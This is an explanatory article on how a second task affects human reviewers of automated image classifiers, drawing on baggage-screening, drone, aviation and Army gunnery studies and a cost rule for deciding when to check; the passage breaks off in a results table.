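# How a second task affects people who review automated image classifications

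## Reviewing an automated classification, and what a second task adds

Automated image classification uses software to sort pictures into categories, such as bags with and without weapons, or drone photographs with and without people. Because the software makes mistakes, organisations often have a person accept or reject its answers. That person is the *reviewer* (many studies use the word "operator") and the software is the *aid*. Reviewers often have another task to do at the same time, such as steering the drone or answering a radio. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, want to know whether reviewers with a second task still look for the aid's errors, how often they accept its answers, and how well they can tell a good aid from a poor one.

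### One review, step by step

Baggage screening is the most familiar case. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) had certified airport screeners and students do this job on a laptop. For each X-ray image of a bag, the aid at its highest level of support either puts a red frame around a suspicious object, under the word "Target", or displays "No target". The screener can search the image to see whether the aid is right (a *check*), then either clicks "OK" or marks the object and clicks "Not OK". At a real checkpoint, "Not OK" would send the bag for a hand search or a test for traces of explosive. The screener can also click immediately, relying on the aid's label without checking it.

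Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, used a simulated drone patrol. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair, a task that represented keeping the drones level. Meanwhile, an automated aid examined four photographs from the drones for a person. If the aid detected one, a red alert appeared and a synthetic voice said "Danger"; otherwise it stayed silent. The screen showed either the crosshair or the photographs, so participants who wanted to check the photographs had to press a button, wait half a second for them to load, and lose sight of the circle, all within a ten-second trial. They could also report the threat without checking the photographs or, when the aid was silent, do nothing.

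In the drone task, participants press a button for each check, so the experimenter has a record of every one. In the baggage task, the image is in front of the screener from the start, so the experimenter cannot tell from a click on "OK" whether the screener searched the image fully or only glanced at it.

Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, describes the reviewer's decision as having up to two stages. The reviewer first considers whether to follow or discard the aid's answer. If more evidence is available, from a photograph, a video feed or a walk to the site, the reviewer must also decide whether to consult it, and this stage takes more time and mental effort.

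### What "70% reliable" means to the reviewer

An aid's *reliability* is the share of its classifications that are correct. Suppose 1,000 bags pass through a checkpoint and 200 contain a weapon. The *base rate*, the share of cases in which the target is present, is then 20%. Suppose also that the aid is right 70% of the time, both on bags with a weapon and on bags without one.

| | Weapon in the bag | No weapon | All bags |
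|---|---|---|---|
| Aid raises an alarm | 140 | 240 | 380 |
| Aid clears the bag | 60 | 560 | 620 |
| All bags | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such decisions, classifies the outcomes as 140 hits, 240 false alarms, 60 misses and 560 correct rejections. The aid is right on 700 of the 1,000 bags, so its reliability is 70%. But its *positive predictive value*, the chance that a "target present" answer is correct, is only 37% (140 of 380 alarms). Its *negative predictive value*, the chance that a "target absent" answer is correct, is 90% (560 of 620 clearances).

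A screener who opens the bags that the aid flags will find no weapon in nearly two out of three. A colleague who sees only the cleared bags will find a weapon in about one in ten. Both use the same aid, but its 70% reliability matches neither screener's experience. If the first screener estimated the aid's reliability at about 40%, that would be far too low, but close to the share of alarms that are correct.

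The positive predictive value follows from the base rate *b*, the hit rate *h* (the share of real targets that set off an alarm) and the false alarm rate *f* (the share of target-free cases that do):

positive predictive value = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)) = 0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37

This value falls as the target becomes rarer. Du and colleagues give the example of an airport where 1% of the luggage contains a threat and the aid is right 95% of the time, both for luggage with a threat and for luggage without one. Only 16% of its alarms are true. Even when the target is common, reliability does not determine the share of alarms that are correct. In Schuler's example, 40 of 100 cases are targets, and the aid catches 32 of them and correctly passes 36 of the other 60 cases. Its reliability is 68%, but 57% of its alarms are correct.

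Threats are rare in practice, but experimenters usually make them much more common to collect enough of them. Du and colleagues put a threat in 30% of trials, and Chavaillaz and colleagues put a weapon in half of their images. When half the images contain a threat, an aid that is equally accurate on images with and without one has equal reliability, positive predictive value and negative predictive value, so the experiment cannot show which of the three the reviewer has noticed.

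The meaning of "reliability" also varies between papers. In *The effects of the reliability of an automatic target recognition system*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues tested 12 expert analysts of radar images. They defined reliability as the positive predictive value, the percentage of items marked by the aid that were real targets. By that definition, the aid in the baggage example would be 37% reliable.

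### Reliability judgements, trust and agreement

Experimenters measure a reviewer's relation to the aid in three ways, and the results often differ.

A *reliability judgement* is the reviewer's own estimate of the aid's reliability, usually as a percentage. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), which describes another drone experiment, defines *trust* as a person's attitude that the drones will help achieve the mission's goal. Participants in that experiment rated the drones' reliability, their own trust and their own confidence separately after each trial. *Agreement* is a behaviour, measured as the share of the aid's answers that the reviewer accepts, with or without a check. It consists of *compliance*, which is accepting "target present" answers, and *reliance*, which is accepting "target absent" answers. The distinction comes from the engineer Joachim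 Meyer, and *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) summarises his view that the two are somewhat independent and respond to different factors. For example, a reviewer may well stop questioning "target absent" answers but go on doubting every "target present" answer.

Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2020) took all three measures in *Some cues are more equal than others*. They gave 120 students X-ray images of bags and an aid that was right either 91% or 72% of the time. Students with the better aid accepted more of its alarms (82% against 67%) and more of its clearances (85% against 77%), and gave it higher reliability estimates. The two groups did not differ on a 12-item trust questionnaire, possibly because each student worked with only one aid and had nothing to compare it with. In Du and colleagues' drone experiment, every participant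 worked with both a poorer and a better aid and knew accuracy figures for each. Mean trust on a 100-point scale was between 53 and 59 for the poorer aid and between 70 and 77 for the better one. The questionnaires also do not fully separate trust from judged reliability, since one of the 12 items is "The system is reliable".

The students' estimates also show two ways a reliability judgement can go wrong. *Calibration* is how close the judgements are to the true reliability. The students were poorly calibrated, rating the better aid about 20 points too low and the poorer aid about 10 points too low. *Resolution* is how far judgements rise and fall with true reliability. The two aids were 19 points apart, but the mean estimates (about 71% and 62%) were only 9 points apart, so the students registered roughly half of the difference. A reviewer can do well on one measure and badly on the other.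 For example, a reviewer who rates every aid exactly 20 points too low has bad calibration but perfect resolution, while one who answers "80%" for every aid may be right on average but has no resolution.

Agreement is the easiest of the measures to misread, partly because many researchers call all of it "reliance". *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), for example, describes measuring "reliance" by how often operators' decisions agreed with the system and how often they switched, and adds separate measures to tell warranted reliance from blind reliance. Du and colleagues use the word more narrowly. They count compliance and reliance only when the participant did not look at the photographs. With their poorer aid, mean compliance was between 18% and 33%. That range is not comparable with the 67% among the baggage students, which includes every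 alarm that a student accepted after searching the image.

High agreement also doesn't prove that a reviewer depends on the aid. In the 1,000-bag example, a perfect reviewer who never looks at the aid's label still agrees with it on 700 bags, compared with all 1,000 for a reviewer who accepts every label without looking at the images. In the experiment with certified screeners, those who used the aid accepted 76% of its alarms and 96% of its clearances. Chavaillaz and colleagues note that these rates are close to the aid's accuracy on each (75% and 100%) and take this as a sign that experts can estimate an aid's performance. The rates are just as consistent with screeners relying on their own judgment, since accurate people agree with an aid about as often as it is right. That explanation also fits the finding that screeners detected weapons no better with the aid than without it. Their trust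 ratings did not correlate with either kind of agreement, though with 12 people only a strong correlation would have shown up.

### What counts as a second task

A *second task* is any job that the reviewer does in the same period as the review, whatever its priority. Schuler notes that some experimenters use the scoring to make one task primary and the other concurrent, while others give participants two primary tasks. Examples of second tasks include holding a circle on a crosshair, searching for words and responding to radio calls.

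Three other kinds of demand can make reviewing harder without adding a second task. Images can be more difficult, as when a bag is densely packed or a harmless object lies over the weapon. They can arrive faster, or the session can last so long that attention flags. Each of these may lead to missed errors, but the reviewer still has only one task. With a second task, checking an image worsens performance on the other task. In the drone experiment, the circle drifted while a participant studied the photographs, so the participant had to choose which task to do less well. We therefore can't infer much about how reviewers divide their attention between two tasks from evidence that they do worse with cluttered images or late in a shift. Some experiments combine these demands, as the drone trials did by adding a ten-second limit to the second task.

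*Task load* is what the work demands, such as the number of tasks and the time allowed for them, and *workload* is how demanding the person finds it. Despite its name, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is the usual questionnaire for measuring workload. People rate how mentally demanding the work was, how physically demanding it was, how much time pressure they felt, how well they think they performed, how much effort it took, and how frustrated they were. Screeners and students in the 2019 baggage experiment faced the same task load, with the same kind of images and the same 20-second limit, but the students rated their time pressure at 11.9 on a 20-point scale and the screeners rated theirs at 6.6. A rise in the NASA-TLX score after an experimenter adds a second task therefore confirms that people found the work more demanding, but it doesn't measure whether they gave up any checks.

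### The usual argument

The common expectation is that a second task makes people worse judges of the aid they are reviewing. It rests on a chain of five steps:

1. A check needs time and attention.
2. A second task takes some of both.
3. The reviewer therefore makes fewer checks, or poorer ones.
4. Judgements of the aid's reliability depend on what the checks turn up.
5. The reviewer's judgements of reliability therefore become less accurate.

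The first step is hard to dispute, though the time a check takes varies. Students in the 2020 baggage experiment took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond to an image with a weapon and 4.1 seconds to one without, presumably because they had to search the whole image before deciding that it held no weapon. The third step does not follow from the first two alone, since a reviewer can keep checking carefully and do the other job less well. Some of Du and colleagues' participants did something similar. They found the tracking dull and preferred to look at the photographs, even when this was not the best strategy for their score.

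The fourth step depends on the reviewer having no other way to learn of the aid's errors, but many laboratory tasks provide one. In the drone experiment in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024), participants learned after every trial whether there had been a threat and whether the aid had been right, so even someone who never checked could have kept an accurate tally of its errors. A baggage screener who clears a bag gets no such feedback.

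The fifth step leaves open the size and direction of the error. If a reviewer checks bags at random and always judges them correctly, doing fewer checks makes the estimate of the aid's accuracy less precise but does not bias it. For an aid that is right 70% of the time, the typical error of the estimate is 2.3 percentage points with 400 such checks and 4.6 with 100, so losing three quarters of the checks would do little harm. It does more harm if a busy reviewer drops some kinds of check and keeps others. In the 1,000-bag example, a reviewer who has time to check only the alarms would find the aid right 37% of the time.

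## How a second task takes time and attention from checking

Suppose a new image arrives every 10 seconds and a full check takes 4 seconds. A reviewer with nothing else to do can check every image with 6 seconds to spare. Now suppose the reviewer also has to steer a vehicle on another screen, and must watch that screen for 7 of every 10 seconds. Looking across to the image and back takes half a second each way. A check then takes 5 seconds, but steering leaves only 3 seconds for it.

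How many checks the reviewer loses depends on whether the steering can wait. If they must steer for 7 seconds in every 10, the remaining 3 seconds are too short for a full check. If they can neglect the steering for a few seconds, they can check one image and catch up on steering by not checking a later one. Over ten images, steering takes 70 of the 100 seconds, and the remaining 30 are enough for six checks.

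| Seconds in every 10 that the second task needs the eyes | Full checks per ten images if the task can wait | Full checks per ten images if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 8 | 0 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 9 | 2 | 0 |

A second task doesn't reduce the number of checks a reviewer makes if it needs their eyes for 5 seconds or less. Beyond 5 seconds, the reviewer makes two fewer checks out of ten for each extra second if the task can wait, and none of the ten if it can't.

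The reviewer can also look at the image for less time. If 3 seconds are left over and switching takes 1 second, the reviewer has 2 seconds for the image. Judging by the response times of the students in the baggage study, that is often long enough to find a weapon but rarely long enough to be sure that there isn't one. A hurried reviewer could still catch many of the weapons that the aid had missed, but would struggle to show that an alarm was false unless the aid had framed the suspicious object, so that only that object needed to be examined.

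This arithmetic assumes that the reviewer does one thing at a time. If the second task is a radio conversation, the reviewer may be able to listen and search the image in the same 7 seconds. Psychologists disagree about when people can overlap two tasks.

### Why two tasks interfere

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described attention as a single limited supply of mental effort that people divide among their tasks. On this account, two tasks interfere when together they require more effort than the person has, whichever senses they involve. A hard conversation on the radio would disrupt the search of an image as much as an equally hard tracking task would, and an easy task of either kind would not disrupt it.

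Other psychologists, notably Alan Welford and Harold Pashler, argued that people can see or hear two things at once but can choose only one response at a time. The main evidence comes from experiments in which two signals follow each other closely and each needs its own response. The shorter the gap between the signals, the longer people take to respond to the second. If this *bottleneck* exists, a reviewer could keep looking at a bag while deciding how to answer a radio call, but would have to finish that decision before deciding whether a dark shape was a gun. The delay would depend on how many decisions the second task required, and the reviewer would lose accuracy only if the image disappeared or time ran out.

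Christopher Wickens, an engineering psychologist, proposed that people have several supplies of attention, or *multiple resources*. His theory gives separate supplies to seeing and hearing, to spatial and verbal material, and to responding as opposed to perceiving and thinking. Tasks interfere most when they draw on the same supplies. Since checking an image is visual and mostly spatial, a visual tracking task should interfere with it more than a spoken task of equal difficulty.

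This prediction is harder to test than it looks because people can look at only one place at a time. Someone watching a second screen can't search a bag at the same moment, however attention works. If reviewers check better with a radio than with a second screen, a designer has good reason to prefer the radio, but the result doesn't prove that the mind has separate supplies of attention for sight and hearing.

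### Monitoring gauges alone and with other tasks

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), a study from aviation research, is the classic comparison of one task with several. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. An aid monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and participants had to notice any it missed. After about 20 minutes of also tracking a target and managing fuel, people whose aid had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose aid alternated between low and high reliability. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the aid's reliability was constant or alternating.

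*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be the multi-task part of this work. Twenty-four adults kept a moving symbol centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks, while the aid monitored four temperature and pressure gauges. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. When the aid detected one, a red light came on and the aid fixed it within 4 seconds. When the aid missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to spot the drifting pointer and press a key.

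For half of the participants, the aid caught the same number of malfunctions in every block, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For the other half, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. The two groups did about equally well in the first block, but in every later block the group with the changing aid detected significantly more of the aid's failures. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate of the group with the constant aid stayed low. When the experimenters turned the aid off for the last 20 minutes, the group that had used the constant aid improved but did not catch up.

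The researchers called the poor detection *complacency*, a term that NASA's incident reporting system used for a self-satisfied lack of vigilance in someone who wrongly assumes that all is well. They inferred this assumption from missed failures, but people can miss failures for other reasons. The experimenters had told participants to focus on tracking and fuel because the aid would handle the gauges, and also to supervise the aid. Someone who concentrated on tracking and fuel might have looked at the gauges too rarely without believing that the aid was reliable. Only gaze recordings, which researchers later made in similar tasks, can show how often people looked.

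A shortage of time doesn't explain the results well either. Both groups had the same two other tasks, yet one caught more than 80% of the failures. Glancing at four gauges takes far less time than searching a packed bag, so the tracking and fuel tasks evidently left enough time for it. The constant group had the same time but didn't use it to check. The extra tasks seem to have mattered because they gave people something else to attend to once the aid looked predictable. This claim is weaker than the usual one, because it implies that a second task reduces checking only among people who have some reason to stop.

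The comparison with monitoring alone has its own weaknesses. If the 24 people in the 1992 report were the participants in the paper's first experiment, only 16 of the 40 remain for the second, and the comparison between one task and three is across separate experiments. When people catch nearly every failure, an effect of reliability is also hard to detect. Monitoring the gauges differs from reviewing images in an important way, because the aid made no false alarms. Participants only had to catch its misses, whereas an image reviewer must also reject false alarms.

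The 1992 report also describes an experiment that removed tasks. Twenty-four young adults performed all three tasks by hand in ten-minute blocks, and in some blocks the computer took over one task. When it took over the tracking or the fuel, participants responded to gauge faults faster. They also detected more faults, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* < .06). The benefit of automating the tracking faded as participants repeated the sequence, so it seems that practised people could watch the gauges about as well with the joystick as without it. The result is tentative because each group had only six people, but it suggests that the interference measured in a first session may overstate the effect on experienced staff.

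Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, followed up the 1993 finding on reliability, but not on the number of tasks. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. With aids as reliable as those in real cockpits, participants monitored very poorly. Their monitoring also got worse with experience, and was worst on the displays that required the most thought. Bailey and Scerbo also tested whether participants would notice a single failure over three sessions. This is closer to airport screening, where real threats are rare, than the gauge task, which had several failures every ten minutes.

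In the 2007 experiments, Bailey and Scerbo's participants monitored less well as reliability rose, but in the 1992 experiment people with the constant 87.5% aid did no worse than people with the constant 56.25% aid. The higher reliability of Bailey and Scerbo's systems may explain the difference. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, which seems to report the same two studies, also reports that people who trusted the automation more monitored it less well. The decline in monitoring with experience and with harder displays might also occur in people who only watched the displays. Everyone in these studies had to fly as well, so the results can't show how much of the decline the flying caused.

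### Gunners who also run a robot

US Army researchers studied a job much closer to image review. The Army planned a combat vehicle with a crew of three and a ground robot, but no dedicated robot operator. A computer model of the crew's workload predicted that the gunner would have the most spare time, so the researchers tested whether a gunner could look for targets around the vehicle and also operate the robot.

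The first experiment, described in Joyner's (2006) master's thesis, compared gunnery alone with gunnery plus a robot task. *Robotic Control In A Multi-Task Environment*, apparently an account of the same experiment, mentions that participants also did some of the robot tasks alone, so the design could measure losses in both tasks. According to the summary in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008), gunners found significantly fewer targets when they also had a robot to look after, and fewest when they had to drive it by remote control. As far as the summary shows, these gunners had no aid, so the loss was in their own searching, which is the skill that checking requires.

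In a 2007 follow-up, the researchers added an aid that pointed out hostile targets without error. Gunners then found more hostile targets and did better at their other tasks. But the aid did not mark neutral figures such as civilians, and gunners found significantly fewer of these both when they had the aid and when they were driving the robot. Chen and Terrence take this as a sign that the gunners were looking less at the gunnery display. Similarly, a reviewer who uses the time saved by a good aid for other work may miss things the aid was not built to find.

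The aid made mistakes only in the 2008 experiment. Twenty-four students rode through a simulated landscape with ten hostile and ten neutral targets, and the aid signalled the direction of hostile targets with a dot on the screen and a vibration at the waist. For half of the students, the aid signalled all ten hostile targets but also gave eight false alarms. For the other half, it gave no false alarms but signalled only two of the ten hostile targets. Both aids were right in 12 of 20 cases, a reliability of 60%, but only 56% of the false-alarm-prone aid's alarms were correct, compared with 100% of the miss-prone aid's.

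Each student did three drives of about 15 minutes. In one, the robot drove itself and the student watched its video for targets. In another, the student also examined still pictures the robot took. In the third, the student drove the robot with a joystick. During all three drives, a recorded voice asked a reasoning or memory question every 33 seconds.

| Targets found | Watching the robot's video | Examining its still pictures too | Driving the robot |
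|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile targets around the vehicle, false-alarm-prone aid | 78% | 55% | 64% |
| Hostile targets around the vehicle, miss-prone aid | 61% | 53% | 50% |
| The robot's targets, false-alarm-prone aid | 91% | 64% | 77% |
| The robot's targets, miss-prone aid | 91% | 74% | 64% |

Across both aids, gunners found significantly more hostile targets while only watching the video than during either of the heavier robot tasks. The miss-prone aid comes closest to measuring checking, because gunners had to find eight of the ten targets without it. If they caught both targets it signalled, they found about half of the other eight while watching video and three of the eight while driving. The students therefore still searched for themselves while driving a robot and answering questions, though less successfully.

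With the false-alarm-prone aid, the students missed between 22% and 45% of the targets even though the aid had pointed to every one. They may have doubted the alarms, or believed them and had no time to respond. Chen and Terrence counted the targets the students found but not the false alarms they rejected, so we can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

The students rated driving the robot as the most demanding task, with a mean workload of 78, compared with 70 for examining stills and 61 for watching video. But with the false-alarm-prone aid, they missed more targets while examining stills than while driving. Examining stills for targets resembles the gunner's own search, so both tasks may have drawn on the same mental resources, as Wickens's theory would suggest. Only 12 students used each aid, so the difference could also be due to chance.

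Driving also reduced correct answers to the spoken questions, though less than it reduced target detection. Averaged over the two aids, correct answers fell from 84% with the video to 79% with driving, while the detection of hostile targets fell from 69% to 57%. The larger loss in the visual task fits the idea that seeing and hearing use separate resources. But those resources can't be wholly separate, because driving affected the answers too, and some shared capacity or bottleneck must explain that loss. The comparison isn't a fair test of either theory, since answering a question every 33 seconds and searching for targets differ in much more than the sense they use. Every student had to answer the questions, so the experiment can't show how the questions affected the gunnery.

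The students also didn't all respond to load in the same way. Chen and Terrence had asked them beforehand how well they could focus and shift their attention. Among students with the miss-prone aid, those who rated themselves poorly seemed to rely on it more as the robot task became heavier, while those who rated themselves highly relied on it about equally throughout. The difference was not statistically significant, but it illustrates how an average can hide differences between reviewers who check less under load and those who don't.

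Reviewers can also keep up their checking but do worse at the other task. Chen and Terrence cite earlier work on drone control by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in which operators with a miss-prone aid gave more visual attention to the raw display and did worse at their other task. The 2008 results for driving are consistent with this, as students with the miss-prone aid found 64% of the robot's targets, against 77% for students with the other aid. For examining stills, however, the group with the miss-prone aid did better, 74% against 64%. Whether the review or the other task suffers evidently depends on more than the kind of errors the aid makes, and may also depend on whether people think a check is worth the time and attention.

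### More drones for each reviewer

Adding more sources of images also increases a reviewer's workload. Rogers and Khasawneh (2019), in *Understanding Reliance and Trust in Decision Aids for UAV Target Identification*, had 30 students look for red dots along the flight paths of two drones in one 20-minute mission and four in another. Students could scan the landscape with a joystick or follow cues from an aid, which caught 90% of the targets for some students and 50% for others. They also answered occasional typed questions from ground control. An eye tracker recorded how long they looked at the drones' pictures.

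With four drones, students with the poorer aid looked at the pictures for significantly longer than students with the better one. So even under a fairly heavy load, people did more of the searching themselves when the aid was less reliable. The experimenters had helped them know when this was needed by telling them whether the drones' sensors were new or worn out, whereas participants in the gauge experiments had to work out the aid's reliability from its failures.

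Rogers and Khasawneh's design could have shown whether students looked less at each picture when they had more drones to watch, but they were still collecting data and reported only the missions with four drones. A full comparison would still not establish the effect of a second task, because two extra drones add more of the same work rather than a different task.

### Spare capacity and dull work

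A second task may not always reduce the number of checks. The strongest reason is that, under the time budget, the reviewer loses no checks until the second task needs more than 5 seconds in every 10. Many real second tasks, such as logging a flight or answering an occasional call, take less than that. People may also have spare mental capacity.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, give some idea of how much people can take in at once. They asked 36 students to judge quickly whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse, sometimes with advice from an aid. They then compared the distributions of response times with and without advice in a *capacity coefficient*:

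capacity coefficient = ln *F*(unaided) / ln *F*(aided)

Here *F* is the share of responses completed by a given moment. The coefficient is 1 if advice leaves people's efficiency unchanged, below 1 if it slows them down and above 1 if it speeds them up. If participants have completed 80% of responses after one second both with and without advice, the coefficient at that moment is 1. If they have completed 90% with advice and 80% without, the coefficient is about 2.1.

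When the advice was correct, the coefficient was generally about 1, meaning students took in the extra information without slowing down or speeding up. But they were slower with an aid that was right only half the time than with no aid. The experiment is only weak evidence for spare capacity, because the advice concerned the same shape and the same decision, whereas a radio call or a drifting crosshair requires a separate decision.

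The tasks in the Army and aviation experiments were demanding. Students in the 2008 gunnery experiment had two visual displays and a stream of questions, and even "only watching" the robot's video meant watching it continuously. We therefore can't infer from those results what happens to a baggage screener who takes a short call every few minutes. The budget suggests that the screener would lose few checks, as long as the calls did not arrive together and each image stayed on the screen until the call ended.

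A second task may also help. People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as a session goes on, and a reviewer who has seen only harmless bags for an hour may be looking without paying much attention. An occasional different task could keep them alert. In the 1993 study, participants who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, which doesn't support this idea. But that kind of gauge work is not especially dull. In the 1992 version, one of the four gauges went wrong about every 40 seconds, and even the better aid left two faults in every ten minutes for the participant to catch.

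Bailey and Scerbo included only one failure in three sessions, which came much closer to real monotony. But they didn't test people who only monitored, so they couldn't show whether flying the aircraft kept participants awake or kept them from looking. Based on the time budget, a short spoken task is the most promising second task, because it could rouse a bored reviewer without taking their eyes off the image. Steering or a second search might rouse the reviewer just as well, but would use time the reviewer needs for checking.

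## When skipping a check is the better choice

A reviewer who skips checks because of a second task may be making the right choice. Each check takes time or attention from the other task, and if the classifier is nearly always right, a check will rarely change the reviewer's answer. Whether a check is worth making depends on how often the classifier is wrong, how much its errors matter and how much the check interferes with the other task.

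### What a check is worth

Schuler gives a rule for deciding whether to check, and credits it to his supervisor, Jessie Yang. Suppose the aid has raised an alarm. The reviewer can accept it unchecked, reject it unchecked, or check it, which always reveals the truth. Let *C* be the cost of checking, in the same units as the values and costs of the possible outcomes. These outcomes now refer to the reviewer's final answer, so a "miss" is a target the reviewer let through, whatever the aid displayed.

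Compared with accepting the alarm, a check makes a difference only if the alarm is false. The reviewer then gains the value of a correct rejection and avoids the cost of a false alarm. If *p* is the positive predictive value, checking beats accepting when

(1 − *p*) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) > *C*

Compared with rejecting the alarm, a check makes a difference only if the alarm is true, so checking beats rejecting when

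*p* × (value of a hit + cost of a miss) > *C*

The reviewer should check only if both conditions hold, which means that *p* must lie in this range:

*C* / (value of a hit + cost of a miss) < *p* < 1 − *C* / (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a reviewer gains 1 point for each correct decision and loses 1 point for each wrong one. If each check deducts 0.1 points, the reviewer should check alarms whose chance of being right is between 5% and 95%. If it deducts 0.5 points, the range narrows to 25% to 75%. If it deducts 1 point, checking never improves the expected score, and the reviewer should accept every alarm if more than half are true and reject every alarm if fewer than half are.

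A second task raises *C* whenever a check makes the reviewer do worse at that task. If the task leaves enough idle time for a check, *C* hardly changes. If it doesn't, the range of alarm accuracy in which checking is worthwhile narrows from both ends, so load can raise or lower agreement. A reviewer who checks every alarm from an aid whose alarms are 80% correct will accept 80% of them. If checking harms the second task too much, the same reviewer should accept them all. With an aid whose alarms are 20% correct, agreement should fall from 20% to zero. An experimenter who averaged over the two aids might conclude that load had no effect.

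The same reasoning applies when the aid reports no target, with the negative predictive value in place of *p* and the two sums of values and costs swapped. In the 1,000-bag example, 37% of alarms and 90% of clearances are correct. With all other values and costs at 1, the screener should check every bag if a check costs 0.1, and only the alarms if it costs 0.3. If it costs 0.8, the screener should check nothing and pass every bag, including those the aid flagged.

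That last answer is absurd for an airport because it depends on rating a missed weapon as no worse than an unnecessary search. If a missed weapon is rated 100 instead of 1 for how bad it is, the screener should check every bag, even when the burden of a check is rated 0.8 on the same scale. We therefore can't use the rule to judge whether a busy reviewer is checking too little until someone decides how bad each kind of error is, and the reviewer and the employer may disagree about that.

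### When the check itself can be wrong

A hurried reviewer can look at an image and still get it wrong. Schuler's rule doesn't allow for this, so the following extension is this reference's own. Suppose a check gives the right answer with probability *q*, and the reviewer always follows it. With all values and costs at 1, checking earns *q* − (1 − *q*) − *C* on average, or 2*q* − 1 − *C*. Accepting the alarm unchecked earns 2*p* − 1. Checking is therefore better than accepting when

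*q* − *C*/2 > *p*

Checking is better than rejecting when *q* − *C*/2 > 1 − *p*. The table gives the range of positive predictive values for which a check is worthwhile.

| Cost of a check | Check always right | Check right 95% of the time | Check right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% to 95% | 10% to 90% | 20% to 80% |
| 0.3 | 15% to 85% | 20% to 80% | 30% to 70% |
| 0.5 | 25% to 75% | 30% to 70% | 40% to 60% |
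| 1.0 | Never | Never | Never |

A second task can make checking less worthwhile by increasing the time or effort it takes and by making it less accurate. Suppose an aid's alarms are right 75% of the time, and a reviewer's checks are right 95% of the time but carry a penalty of 0.1 for time and effort. The reviewer should check. If a second task only raises the penalty to 0.3, or only lowers the accuracy to 85%, the reviewer should still check. If it does both, the reviewer should accept the alarms unchecked.

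A poor check can do harm even if it takes no time or effort. If the aid's alarms are right 90% of the time and a rushed glance is right 80% of the time, a reviewer who relies on the glance will make twice as many errors as one who accepts every alarm. Looking carefully at a few images would be better than glancing at all of them, provided the reviewer can pick out the ones most likely to be misclassified.

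The relevant accuracy is the reviewer's accuracy on the images in question. A reviewer may classify 95% of all bags correctly but do much worse on the cluttered ones that the aid tends to misclassify. The extension also assumes that all errors are equally bad. If a missed target is much worse than a false alarm, a sensible reviewer wouldn't clear a flagged bag after finding nothing in a quick look.

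### How often people check

Schuler's meta-analysis compares these predictions with what people do. He searched for experiments published between January 1996 and June 2021 in which people used an imperfect aid while doing at least one other task. He kept 22 studies from 25,823 search results. He related the aid's predictive values to how often people checked its answers and how often they accepted them without checking.

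People checked the aid's answers less when those answers were more likely to be correct. For every 10-point rise in positive predictive value, checks of alarms fell by about 5 points and unchecked acceptance rose by about 7. For every 10-point rise in negative predictive value, checks of "target absent" answers fell by about 9 points and unchecked acceptance rose by about 9. When the predictive value was above about 70% for alarms or 60% for "target absent" answers, people were more likely to accept an answer unchecked than to check it.

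Only three articles reported data on checking alarms and only two on checking "target absent" answers, while 12 and nine, respectively, reported unchecked acceptance. Schuler takes the crossing points as a sign that people check appropriately, partly because an earlier review by Wickens and Dixon (2007) found that aids do more good than harm above a reliability of about 70%. But that review compared having an aid with having none, rather than checking its answers with accepting them unchecked. By the rule, the right crossing point depends on the stakes and on the time and effort a check takes, so no single figure would suit every experiment.

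A straight line also can't capture the rule's prediction that people should stop checking alarms that are almost always false. In four experiments by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues (2014), which Schuler summarises, participants ran a simulated chemical plant while doing another task, with alarms that were correct between 10% and 90% of the time. They ignored many of the least reliable alarms when they had no way to check them, but far fewer when they could check. In the two experiments that made checking harder or the other task heavier, the rate of checking was highest when about 30% of alarms were correct and fell as alarms became more or less reliable. Participants also ignored more alarms when the other task became heavier, as the rule predicts for alarms that are usually false.

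People may also give extra weight to missed targets. Schuler describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) in which unchecked acceptance of alarms fell by roughly 25% when their positive predictive value dropped from 90% to 70%. Unchecked acceptance of "target absent" answers fell by a similar amount when their predictive value dropped only from 98% to 93%. This makes sense if participants regarded a miss as much worse than a false alarm. Across the meta-analysis, however, unchecked acceptance was not significantly more sensitive to one kind of error than to the other.

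### An experiment in which no check paid

Schuler also ran an experiment in which 125 students each did 100 trials of a drone simulation like Du and colleagues'. The students had to leave the tracking display to check the photographs. They earned up to 10 points for tracking and 5 for a correct answer about the photographs. A wrong answer earned nothing, and a correct report of a threat earned less the longer it took. Nobody told the students how accurate the aid was, but they learned after every trial whether it had been right.

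Each student worked with one of five aids. All five were right between 62% and 70% of the time, but the share of trials with a threat ranged from 10% to 50%, so the aids had very different predictive values. The table compares the students' behaviour in the first 25 and last 25 trials.

| Alarms correct | Alarms checked | Alarms accepted unchecked | Alarms rejected unchecked | "Clear" answers correct | "Clear" answers checked |
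|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 66% → 59% | 26% → 6% | 8% → 36% | 96% | 50% → 33% |
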